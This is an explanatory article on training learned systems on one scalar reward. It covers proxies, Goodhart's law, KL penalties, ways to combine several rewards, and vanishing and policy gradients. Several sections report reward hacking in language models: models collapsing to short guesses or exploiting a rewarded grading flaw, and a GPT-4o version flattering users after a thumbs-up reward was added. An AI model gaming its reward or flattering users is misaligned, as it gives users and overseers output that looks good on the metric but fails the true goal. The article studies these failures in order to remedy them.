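# Failures of training learned systems on a single scalar objective, and their remedies

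## How a system is trained on one number, and where this can fail

Machine learning builds software by adjusting it using data instead of writing out its rules. Most forms of machine learning adjust the software to improve a single number, called the scalar objective. Training lowers this number if it measures errors and raises it if it measures successes. For a spam filter, the number measures how badly the filter sorts past mail. For a chess program, it may be the number of games won. A chatbot is typically trained on at least two objectives, first how well it predicts the next word of a text and later how highly human or automated judges score its answers.

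The people who build such systems seldom care about the number itself. They want good advice or less spam, and they use the number because a computer can calculate it millions of times without asking anyone. So a system can score very well and still disappoint them, for more than one reason.

Suppose a video site's recommender chooses which video to offer each viewer next, and its engineers train it to raise watch time, the minutes people spend watching. YouTube has done something close to this. According to its own account of its recommendation system, it learned in 2011 that people who click on a video may not watch it, and it added watch time as a signal in 2012. It also told video makers that it now favoured suggestions that lengthen a whole viewing session, not only the next view. YouTube has since added surveys, likes and shares, so a recommender that uses watch time alone is a simplification,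 but a reasonable one.

### Parameters, losses and rewards

The recommender's policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes (a viewer's history, the hour, the device) into what it does. Often the rule outputs probabilities, say 50% for a documentary and 50% for a stunt compilation, and the software picks a video at random according to them. The rule depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest systems have billions of them. Training changes the recommender's behaviour by changing these parameters.

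Where engineers have the right answer to compare with, they train on a loss, a number that measures error. Suppose the software predicts that a viewer will watch for 9 minutes and the viewer leaves after 5. A common loss squares the difference, which gives 16. Gradient descent then computes, for every parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved a hair, and nudges each one in the direction that lowers the loss. Ananthaswamy, in *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?*, describes this as sharing out the blame for an error among the parameters. In symbols,

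θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L (the gradient) for the list of slopes, and η for the size of the step.

Choosing a video has no right answer of that kind. The viewer watches or leaves, and the software receives only a score, the reward, for the choice it made, with no hint of how the other videos would have done. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for this situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that starts out flipping a heater on and off at random. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and over many rounds it comes to switch the heater on when the room is cold. The loop is the same in bigger systems: observe, act, receive a score, then change the parameters so that whatever scored well becomes more probable.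 When actions have later consequences, the quantity to maximise is the expected sum of rewards over the whole run,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where π is the policy and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A numerical example shows one turn of the loop. Suppose viewers watch the stunt compilation for 12 minutes on average and the documentary for 8, so a policy that picks each half the time averages 10 minutes per recommendation. Let a single parameter θ set the compilation's probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ is 0. The recommender shows the compilation and gets 12 minutes. The choice's advantage is 2, the amount by which this exceeds the average expected in this situation. The update to θ is the product of the step size (here 0.5), the advantage (2) and the rate at which θ raises the logarithm of the chosen video's probability (0.5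 at even odds). θ therefore rises by 0.5, which raises the compilation's probability to 62% and average watch time to about 10.5 minutes. If the recommender had shown the documentary instead, the advantage would have been −2 and the rate −0.5, so θ would have risen by the same amount. Real viewers vary a great deal, so real systems average over many sessions before each step. The calculation takes no account of what either video contains or whether watching it did anyone any good.

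### Why engineers use a single number

Gradient descent more or less requires a single number to minimize. At each step, a parameter can only go up or down, and the slope of the loss determines which. If a recommender is trained on two losses, one for lost minutes of use and one for complaints, each parameter has two slopes. When they point in opposite directions, training stalls until someone decides how many lost minutes equal one complaint, which combines the two losses into one.

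A single number is also attractive because it makes any two models comparable. It ranks one above the other or ties them, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Mathematicians call such a ranking a total preorder. An engineer with forty candidate recommenders can rank them overnight. If minutes and complaints were kept apart, many pairs would have no ranking, because one model would do better on minutes and the other on complaints. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that most optimisation uses a function to score each option in a space and then chooses one that scores highly. Managers find a single score convenient too. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube uses its corporate metrics as targets for most business and technical decisions, including how it pays staff.

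Training a system on one number also has a basis in decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats picking the policy with the greatest expected reward as a case of maximizing expected utility, the standard rule for rational choice under uncertainty. However, that rule assumes a utility, a number that already accounts for everything the chooser cares about, and an engineer's count of minutes does not.

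### Four ways the recommender can fail

The true objective is what the engineers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here it might be that viewers are glad, on reflection, of the time they spent. Watch time is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the true objective. For chatbots, the proxy is often the output of a reward model, which engineers train on human or automated judgements of sample answers so that it can score new ones. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that a reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". This holds literally within the training loop, because the true objective can affect the parameters only to the extent that the reward reflects it.

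Watch time doesn't measure whether a video is true or whether the viewer loses sleep. A viewer who finishes a language lesson and one who stays up until three watching random clips may both log forty minutes. YouTube says of its own metric that "not all watchtime is equal". Two policies that differ only in things the metric omits get the same score, and training will favor a small gain in minutes over any loss in those things. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes this kind of objective as implicitly indifferent to the rest of the environment. It gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, which will probably knock over a vase in its path.

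Training can fail even when minutes watched are exactly the right thing to count. Suppose a viewer accepts ten recommendations in a row and stays for two hours, giving a score of 120. The score doesn't show which recommendations kept the viewer watching. The third video may have been the main reason, or the cause may have been something unrelated, such as rain. Working out which decisions, and which parameters behind them, were responsible for a result is the problem of credit assignment. If the training method does this badly, the policy improves slowly or learns behaviors that had nothing to do with the good result.

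Another failure comes from using watch time as evidence of satisfaction. Unlike sleep, satisfaction was reflected in the number, through its correlation with watch time. Before any training on watch time, the correlation may have been decent, since people tend to watch for longer when they like a video. But a recommender optimised heavily for watch time will also find videos that keep people watching for other reasons, such as a reveal that the presenter keeps putting off or a quarrel spread over twelve videos. This weakens the correlation, and past some point watch time keeps rising while satisfaction falls. Researchers call this stage overoptimisation. They use the term reward hacking when a policy scores well through behaviour that fails the true objective.

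The recommender can also change its own audience. After six months of stunt compilations, some viewers have acquired a taste for them and others have left the site. The engineers retrain on the new logs, in which watch times for stunts are longer than before, and the next version recommends more of them. An accuracy check on those logs would find nothing wrong, because the new version correctly predicts what these viewers will watch, but the earlier version helped shape this audience. A change in a system's data caused by its own outputs is called auto-induced distribution shift.

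### Measuring how far training has moved a policy

Engineers who distrust a proxy often limit how far training may carry the policy from where it began. The model as it stood before optimisation against the reward is the reference policy, and the usual gauge of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities over the same options. For each option, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the new probability:

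KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here y runs over the options. The result is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

If a reference policy offers the compilation and the documentary at 50% each, and the trained policy offers them at 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. If the reference policy instead offers the compilation only 1% of the time and the trained policy offers it half the time, the probability moves by 49 points rather than 40, but the divergence is 1.61 nats, more than four times as large. As Lambert explains, the divergence grows large when the new model puts substantial probability on outputs that were unlikely under the reference model. This is useful because engineers have the least experience of whether the proxy still holds for those outputs.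 The divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two policies in the first calculation changes the result to 0.511 nats.

In training, engineers commonly multiply the divergence by a coefficient β and subtract the result from the reward, so a larger β penalizes movement away from the reference policy more heavily. At 90% compilations the recommender earns 11.6 minutes on average, 1.6 more than the reference policy. If β is 2 minutes per nat, the penalty is 0.74 minutes, which is less than the gain. If β is 5 minutes per nat, the penalty is 1.84 minutes, which is more than the gain, and the policy with the highest reward after the penalty shows the compilation about 69% of the time. The divergence measures any departure from the reference policy, good or bad, so a policy may diverge a lot because it has improved, or do harm after diverging only a little.

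### Where the worries came from

In 1961, Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described the credit assignment problem, which is how to divide credit for a result among the decisions that led to it. He supposed that winning a game of chess involves a million decisions and asked whether each could receive a millionth of the credit. That works if the decisions are independent enough of one another, but a system whose decisions are that independent is correspondingly weak at solving problems.

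The best-known statement about proxies, now called Goodhart's law, comes from monetary economics. In a paper on monetary targets at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, Charles Goodhart suggested that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted by Takeda and Ueda). Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* notes that Goodhart called it a throwaway remark.

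Modern safety researchers took up these questions from 2016, often starting from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al.). Their vocabulary has never quite settled. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists faulty reward functions, Goodhart's law, Campbell's law, distributional shift and reward hacking among the names in use for similar failures. *Concrete Problems* sorts accidents by where the process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, may have the right one but find it impractical to evaluate often, or may have the right one and still get bad behaviour because the training data were poor or the model too limited.

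They also argued that the same causes of bad objectives recur across very different systems, in reply to the objection that a bad objective is just one designer's mistake, to be fixed by choosing a better one next time. A robot can confirm that an office is clean only through imperfect sensors, so its reward has to depend on what it sees. An advertising system that prints popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular, until the click count is a poor measure of which adverts are useful. If the causes are that general, they call for research as well as more careful design.

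## Turning several goals into one number

Most systems have more than one goal. A video recommender should keep people watching and draw few complaints, and a chatbot should be correct, brief and safe. Training needs a single number, so engineers have to combine such goals into one. Researchers have argued since at least 2004 about whether one number can always express what the engineers want.

### What a single reward can express

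The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is that any goal "can be well thought of as maximization of the expected value" of a sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when this holds. It defines a history as the full record of what a system observed and did, and a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between gambles over them. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the preferences do. The reward can depend only on the latest observation and action, but the discount factor may differ from one event to another.

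Such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions, or axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues added the last one in the table, temporal γ-indifference.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Serving values that nobody can compare, such as justice and mercy |
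| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Following a majority vote, which can go round in a circle |
| Independence | If A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of C | Keeping an average below a limit |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety first, whatever the cost |
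| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor that depends only on that event | Never doing the same thing twice running |

Engineers probably violate independence more often than they realise, because an ordinary limit on an average is enough to violate it. Suppose a video site wants as many minutes as possible with at most 5 complaints per thousand views. Policy A earns 10 minutes per view and 5 complaints per thousand, B earns 14 minutes and 8 complaints, and C earns 6 minutes and none. The site prefers A to B, since B exceeds the limit. If the site instead runs C half the time, using A for the other half gives an average of 8 minutes and 2.5 complaints, while using B gives 10 minutes and 4 complaints. Both blends respect the limit, so the site now prefers the one containing B.

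*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) uses the Allais paradox to point out that some attitudes to risk break the same axiom, independence. Many people would take a sure $1 million over a gamble that pays $5 million with 10% probability, $1 million with 89% and nothing with 1%. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, and under independence this removal should not change anyone's preference.

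The fifth axiom fails when the worth of an action depends on what came before it. In one example from Bowling and colleagues, a system receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1, and its designers want a high total with low variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number gives exactly 1 every time. If the designers subtract more than 2 points per unit of variance, they prefer the second strategy, which requires the system to remember the first number.

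Adding the first number to the reward function's inputs fixes this failure. The same fix works for any goal that satisfies the other four axioms, because each history then has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the resulting change in utility. However, the reward function may need the entire history as input.

The theorem is useful as a checklist, and it guarantees that a suitable reward exists for preferences that are already consistent over every gamble. The hard part is specifying those preferences, and no engineering team has a list of them. In the later paper, Abel, who worked on both, and his co-authors recommend keeping the hypothesis while staying aware of what a designer gives up by writing down a reward.

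### The argument over scalar rewards

Sutton and three DeepMind colleagues later made a bolder claim. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence, including perception, language and social skill, can arise from maximising one reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program whose only reward was +1 for winning a game of Go and −1 for losing. AlphaZero learned openings, shapes and endgames as part of learning to win. Earlier Go programmers had studied these as separate problems and struggled to combine them.

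Silver and colleagues reply that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and even risk aversion. They prefer methods for the general problem of maximising cumulative reward, because such methods also cover the special cases. Any system that acts also has to settle its trade-offs somehow. A taxi that slows for a yellow light gives up some punctuality for safety, whether or not anyone specified how to weigh the two.

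In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue instead that a method that handles lists of rewards is more general, because a single reward is a list with one entry. They also give practical reasons for keeping rewards separate. A system that records minutes and complaints separately can learn good policies for several trade-offs at once and switch between them when priorities change. If something goes wrong, a reviewer can see which goal the system sacrificed, whereas a record of only the total would show just that the chosen action had the highest total.

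Their biological argument is less decisive. Animals pursue food, water, company and relief from pain as separate drives, and the brain values food more when the animal is hungry. But Vamplew and colleagues accept that these drives came from evolution, which they treat as having the single objective of reproductive fitness, and this seems to support Silver and colleagues. Vamplew and colleagues reply that an artificial agent would have to rebuild its own internals to develop separate drives this way, and that designers can more easily supply several rewards from the start.

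If safety has strict priority over speed, no gain in speed can justify a loss of safety. A large weight on safety can guarantee this only when outcomes are certain. If speed scores run from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 points per accident makes any accident worse than any delay. But a 1-in-1,000 risk of an accident lowers the average score by only about 0.1 points, so a slightly faster route can outweigh it. Raising the penalty only lowers the risk at which this happens. Strict priority violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, so no finite weight can enforce it.

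### A compromise that no weighting selects

The other mathematical objection is that a weighted sum may never select a balanced policy, whatever the weights. For example, on two goals, policy A scores (10, 0), B scores (4, 4) and C scores (0, 10). If the first goal has weight w between 0 and 1 and the second has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w for A, 4 for B and 10(1 − w) for C. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so A or C always totals at least 5, which is more than B's 4.

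Yet B isn't obviously a bad policy, since neither A nor C matches it on both goals. B is on the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option matches on every goal and beats on at least one. It lies on a concave part of the front, a dent below the straight line from A to C. If B scored (6, 6) instead, it would lie beyond that line and win for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A rule that ranks policies by their lower score puts B first even at (4, 4), since A and C each score 0 on one goal.

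A good defense of weighted sums is that choosing between A and C by coin toss gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than B on both goals. B is therefore unnecessary for anyone who cares only about averages over many cases, and the objection applies only where every single outcome must be balanced. An advertiser might not mind alternating between extremes, but a patient would mind a great deal if the alternatives were full pain relief with no treatment and full treatment with no pain relief.

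Even then, one number per outcome can be enough. Scoring each outcome by the worse of its two results gives B a 4 every time and the coin toss a 0 every time. Only the weighted sum fails here, and much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from treating "a single reward" and "a weighted sum" as the same thing. But if the two results build up over many steps, the worse of the two totals is generally no longer a sum of separate rewards for each step, and the fifth axiom fails again.

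The coin toss also raises a practical problem. With equal weights, A, C and every mixture of them total 5, so training on that sum does not favour the balanced mixture and may well leave the system at A. A designer who wants (5, 5) has to specify it explicitly, for example by maximising the first goal while requiring the second to average at least 5.

### Five ways to combine rewards

Suppose engineers train a chatbot on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another reward of 1 for a short one. A *weighted sum* multiplies each reward by a fixed number and adds the results. The weights mean little if the rewards have different scales. If the engineers instead subtracted one point per token (a word or piece of a word), a difference of 300 tokens would far outweigh the one point for correctness.

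*Separate normalisation* removes the rewards' units. For a group of answers to the same problem, engineers subtract each reward's average and divide by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together. As a side effect, a quality earns more credit when it is rare. If four answers out of eight are short, each gets 1 for brevity, but if only one is short, it gets 2.65. Normalisation also does not account for which goal matters more.

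Engineers can use a *constraint* to keep the average of one reward above a floor while they maximise another. The usual Lagrangian method adds the constrained reward to the objective with a weight that rises while the average is below the floor and falls once it is above. Engineers then have to choose a minimum level for one reward, which is often easier to justify than an exchange rate between the two.

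*Strict priority*, or lexicographic order, compares policies on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties. *Gating* applies a similar idea to each answer. For example, if brevity counts only when an answer is correct, a short correct answer might earn 1, a long correct one 0.5, and a wrong one 0 at any length. Each answer gets a single number, so standard training methods work without modification.

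### Why a sum drifts to the easier reward

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when one reward is easier to earn than another. Its model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity, each worth 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions. The first earns nothing. The second, the auxiliary action, always earns the auxiliary reward and also earns the primary one with probability η, the compatibility of the two rewards. The third, the primary action, earns both rewards with probability η. When it doesn't earn both, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, the primary success rate, and otherwise earns nothing.

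The table below lists the average rewards for a compatibility of 0.1 and a primary success rate of 0.9. The last column uses the gating values above.

| Action | Primary | Auxiliary | Sum | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Primary | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.505 |

So the sum favours the auxiliary action even though the primary one succeeds nine times in ten. The gap of 0.09 equals (1 − η)(1 − ρ), the probability that the primary action earns no reward.

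Li and colleagues prove that this happens with any symmetric rule (one that treats the two rewards as interchangeable) whose output never falls when a reward rises and is higher for one success than for none. They study GRPO, a training method that scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. If η and ρ are both below 1, the average GRPO update eventually moves all the probability to the auxiliary action, whatever the starting policy.

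The proof mainly compares the two actions case by case. When both rewards arrive together, the actions do equally well. In all other cases, only the auxiliary action is guaranteed one reward. It therefore has the higher average advantage at every stage of training, and its lead compounds as the policy samples it more often.

The drift can start late. In one calculation, the policy began with 45% on the primary action, 5% on the auxiliary action and 50% on a third action that earns nothing. The primary action's share rose at first because it earned more than the third, but the auxiliary action's share then grew to more than 99% after about 10,000 updates. Li and colleagues also assumed a true objective that weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1. The final policy scored 0.19 on that objective, while the primary action would have scored 0.83.

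The optimiser is working correctly here, because the auxiliary action has the higher sum. Designers who value the two rewards equally should be content with that action. Li and colleagues call the outcome hacking only when the primary action scores higher on the true objective. If only correctness counts, it does so whenever ρ is above zero. The theorem also depends on the auxiliary reward being the easier one.

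Reducing the weight on the auxiliary reward does not always work. With exact averages, it works if the auxiliary weight is less than ρ times the primary weight. But ρ varies from prompt to prompt, and on hard prompts GRPO cancels the weight. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and only two earn the auxiliary reward for being short. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the short answers get an advantage of 1.73 whether brevity is worth 1 point or 0.001 points. With ρ at 0.2 or below, Li and colleagues found no safe weight from either starting point they tried.

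Under gating, a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. Li and colleagues prove that the average update leads to the primary action from any starting point, as long as the gate is on the primary reward, ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

### What happened in training

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. In one setting, the auxiliary reward favored answers under 200 tokens. In the other, it imitated a grading flaw by rewarding any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table gives the final pass@4, the share of held-out problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

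| Rule | 4B, brevity: pass@4 | 4B, brevity: mean tokens | 4B, negative: pass@4 | 1.7B, negative: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
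| Pay only if both succeed | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 0.387 |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

Nine tokens is only enough for a guess. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, the smaller model trained on the equal sum replied with just 1 (the answer is 4). Such guesses were right about a fifth of the time on the 4B model. This probably explains why even rewarding only joint success failed there, since short guesses were sometimes rewarded and long correct solutions never were.

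Gating lowered pass@4 by about 5 points compared with training on correctness alone, but made the answers 44% shorter. A third of the answers were both correct and short, compared with 12% for the correctness-only model. Results were similar for writing programs. When the reward included running in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, the 4B model's pass@4 fell to 0.108 with the equal sum but stayed at 0.585 with gating.

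With the negative-answer reward, the 0.9 and 0.1 weighting worked on the 4B model but collapsed on the smaller one, so a weight tested at one size may fail at another. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse, and a coefficient of 1 stopped the model from learning much.

The constraint result is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues adapted the method themselves and put the floor on the auxiliary reward, requiring at least half the answers to be short. Once the model met this requirement, the extra weight on short answers fell to zero within about twenty steps and training continued for correctness alone, but accuracy never recovered. This shows how hard the damage is to undo, but not how well the method would have worked with a floor on correctness, the constraint most designers would want.

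Li and colleagues chose the gate reward by briefly training a copy of the model on each reward alone and picking the one that moved the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. That was correctness every time, and the other rewards moved the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as far. Designers who already know which goal comes first don't need this test. Li and colleagues note that a small movement doesn't prove that a reward matches the true objective.

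The damage from the brevity reward varied with the model. Li and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for answers under 128 tokens. The equal sum kept accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, because the model learned to reason briefly. Accuracy reached 0.63 with gating and 0.77 with training on correctness alone. Most of the loss relative to training on correctness alone came from the demand for brevity itself, and gating could do little about it. The negative-answer reward was as harmful as before. With it, the equal sum lowered the same model's pass@4 to 0.075, while gating reached 0.936.

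Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found even larger differences between models. They compared nine existing ways of combining accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and one of their own. In 19 of 30 training runs on a set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell well below its peak while another goal improved. Eighteen of these runs were on two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used the plain weighted sum on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The falls were milder than the collapses that Li and colleagues saw. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base was trained on a weighted sum, its accuracy peaked at about 0.50 and ended at 0.36, compared with a final accuracy of 0.54 when it was trained on accuracy alone.

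They explain this with a rule for a single small update. A goal improves if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score across the model's own answers, and declines if the covariance is negative. For example, suppose the model gives four answers: one correct and long, two wrong and short, and one wrong and long. With equal weights, their scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Accuracy's covariance with the score is +0.0625, so the update raises accuracy. Doubling the weight on brevity changes the scores to 1, 2, 2 and 0 and the covariance to −0.0625, so the update lowers accuracy.

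Lu and Jiang built a controller that raises a goal's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. At the best setting, it raised the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base from 0.36 to 0.44 but made the output somewhat less concise. The controller could not prevent a summarising model's summaries from shrinking from 44 tokens to about 4, because the covariance gave almost no warning of the change.

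The auxiliary rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments were artificial, but commercial systems also combine rewards. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings helped make a 2025 version of GPT-4o flatter its users.

### Choosing a rule

The choice depends mainly on what the designers would want when the goals conflict in a single case. If they would accept a loss on one goal for a large enough gain on another, at a fairly steady rate, a weighted sum takes the least work and is the easiest rule to explain. They have to check that the rate holds in hard cases as well as easy ones. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another, and designers who use a weighted sum have to accept that risk. Normalisation is worth adding when the units differ, although it gives the designers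 less control over how much each goal counts.

A constraint works well when people already state the requirement as a rate, such as at most 5 complaints per thousand views. The floor or limit should be set on the goal that must not be sacrificed. A constraint requires some tuning, and because it applies to an average, it allows terrible individual cases as long as enough good ones offset them.

On present evidence, gating is the better choice when one bad case is unacceptable and a computer can check each answer. It lowers accuracy by a few points and gives no guidance on wrong answers, so the model will learn little if it almost never succeeds. Gating also depends heavily on a reliable check. If a program's unit tests are easy to fool, a program that fools them passes the gate and receives the other rewards as well.

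Strict priority is for the rare goal that nothing else can outweigh. Lower goals count only between policies that tie on the top one, and exact ties hardly ever occur when measurements are noisy. Designers therefore tend to need a margin within which they treat policies as equal, which makes strict priority close to a constraint. If priorities are likely to change after deployment, designers can instead follow Vamplew and colleagues and train policies for several trade-offs, but this takes more computing and someone must then choose among the policies.

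Whatever rule combines the rewards, logging each one separately and training one comparison model on the main goal alone takes little effort. The usual warning sign is an auxiliary reward that climbs towards its maximum while the main one stalls or falls. The comparison has to run to the end of training. When Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the sum of the correctness and negative-answer rewards, its accuracy kept pace with that of the correctness-only model for most of the run, then fell to 0.044.

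## How one score is spread over layers and actions

However engineers combine their goals into one score, training has to turn that score into changes to billions of parameters. For a chatbot that solves mathematics problems, this requires two kinds of credit assignment. Structural credit assignment means working out which parameters were responsible for each word, and temporal credit assignment means working out which of several thousand words made the final answer right or wrong.

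Calculus solves the structural problem exactly, though the practical difficulty has been keeping the gradients from becoming too small or too large to use. The temporal problem has no such exact solution, because engineers seldom see what would have happened if the network had acted differently.

### Passing blame back through the layers

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. In the simplest case every layer holds a single number h and computes

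hᵢ = σ(wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where w and b are the layer's parameters and σ is a fixed curve. One common choice is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, starts at the loss and works backwards. By the chain rule, the effect of an early layer on the loss is a product with one factor for each later layer:

∂L/∂h₁ = ∂L/∂hₙ × ∂hₙ/∂hₙ₋₁ × … × ∂h₂/∂h₁

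Each factor after the first is a weight w times the slope of σ, and the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25. With weights of 1, passing back through 20 layers shrinks the gradient to at most 0.25²⁰, or about 10⁻¹², of its original size, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. A step size that suits the last layer then leaves the first one practically unchanged, even if the first layer caused the error. Gradients explode when the factors are larger than 1. A factor of 1.5 over 20 layers multiplies the gradient by about 3,300, and a single update can then ruin the network's weights.

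Real layers hold thousands of numbers, so the factors are matrices, but the same thing happens. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio analysed networks that read a sequence one item at a time and reuse the same weights for each item. For them, a 100-word text is as deep as 100 layers. They proved that, with the sigmoid, the influence of distant words must vanish if the weight matrix stretches every vector less than fourfold. With tanh, a similar curve with a maximum slope of 1, the influence must vanish if the matrix shrinks every vector. Exceeding these limits makes an explosion possible but not certain.

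The gradient in these networks sums contributions from near and distant words, and only the contributions from distant words vanish. The loss therefore still falls during training, and the network learns links between neighbouring words but misses links between distant ones.

Pascanu and colleagues dealt with exploding gradients by clipping, which shrinks the gradient to a fixed length whenever it exceeds a threshold but cannot restore a gradient that has vanished.

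### What fixed vanishing gradients, and what remains

The first widely used remedy was gating. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1997 long short-term memory network has a memory cell which, in its usual form, is updated at each step by multiplying its old content by a gate value between 0 and 1 and adding new content. If the gate stays at 0.99, a gradient travelling back along the cell for 20 steps keeps 82% of its size. The network learns when to keep the cell's content and when to forget it.

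A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + F(x) instead of F(x). The layer's factor in the product becomes 1 + F′(x), which stays near 1 when F′ is small. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) multiplies out the product for a whole network and shows that the gradient at an early layer is the late layer's gradient, unchanged, plus a second term that has passed through the weights. The second term is unlikely to cancel the first across a whole batch of examples.

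Gradients can still explode with residual connections. If F′ is 0.25 at each of 20 layers, the gradient is multiplied by 1.25²⁰, or about 87. Normalisation helps by rescaling the numbers inside a layer to a standard spread.

According to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), careful starting weights and normalisation had already largely solved the problem of vanishing gradients, though residual connections often get the credit. The paper used residual connections to fix a different problem. Without them, its 34-layer image classifier made more errors than its 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%) and did worse even on its training data, although its gradients were of a healthy size. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but gradient descent did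 not find that solution. With a residual connection, a layer passes its input through unchanged whenever its learned function F is zero, and the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%.

Some layers in very deep networks still contribute little, even though gradients reach them. In many language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that grows with depth, so the later additions are small by comparison. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced each layer of a 32-layer model in turn with its best linear approximation. For 14 of the layers, the loss rose by no more than 10%.

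Muhtar and colleagues gained 4.6 points of accuracy on a smaller 32-layer model by combining several methods that reduce the number of active connections. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested deeper models. Models with one older arrangement of normalisation failed to train at 192 or more layers, and those with the usual modern arrangement did worse at 512 layers than at 256. A new design kept improving up to 512 layers, though the result at that depth comes from one run.

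### The policy gradient

Backpropagation computes how each parameter affects the probability of a word. Training also has to determine how much to raise or lower each word's probability, and the usual method is the policy gradient when the only feedback is a score for the whole attempt.

Let τ be one complete attempt, or episode, made up of observations s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, …, and let R(τ) be its score. The average score is a sum over all possible episodes:

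J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) R(τ)

Changing the parameters θ changes only the probabilities, so the gradient is Σ ∇P_θ(τ) R(τ). Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible episodes. However, the slope of a logarithm is ∇ln P = ∇P / P, so P∇ln P can replace ∇P. The sum then becomes an average over episodes that the policy actually produces:

∇J = E[R(τ) ∇ln P_θ(τ)]

The probability of an episode is a product. Some of its factors are the policy's probabilities for its actions, and the others describe how the world responds. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the world's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. This leaves

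∇J = E[(R(τ) − b) Σₜ ∇ln π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)]

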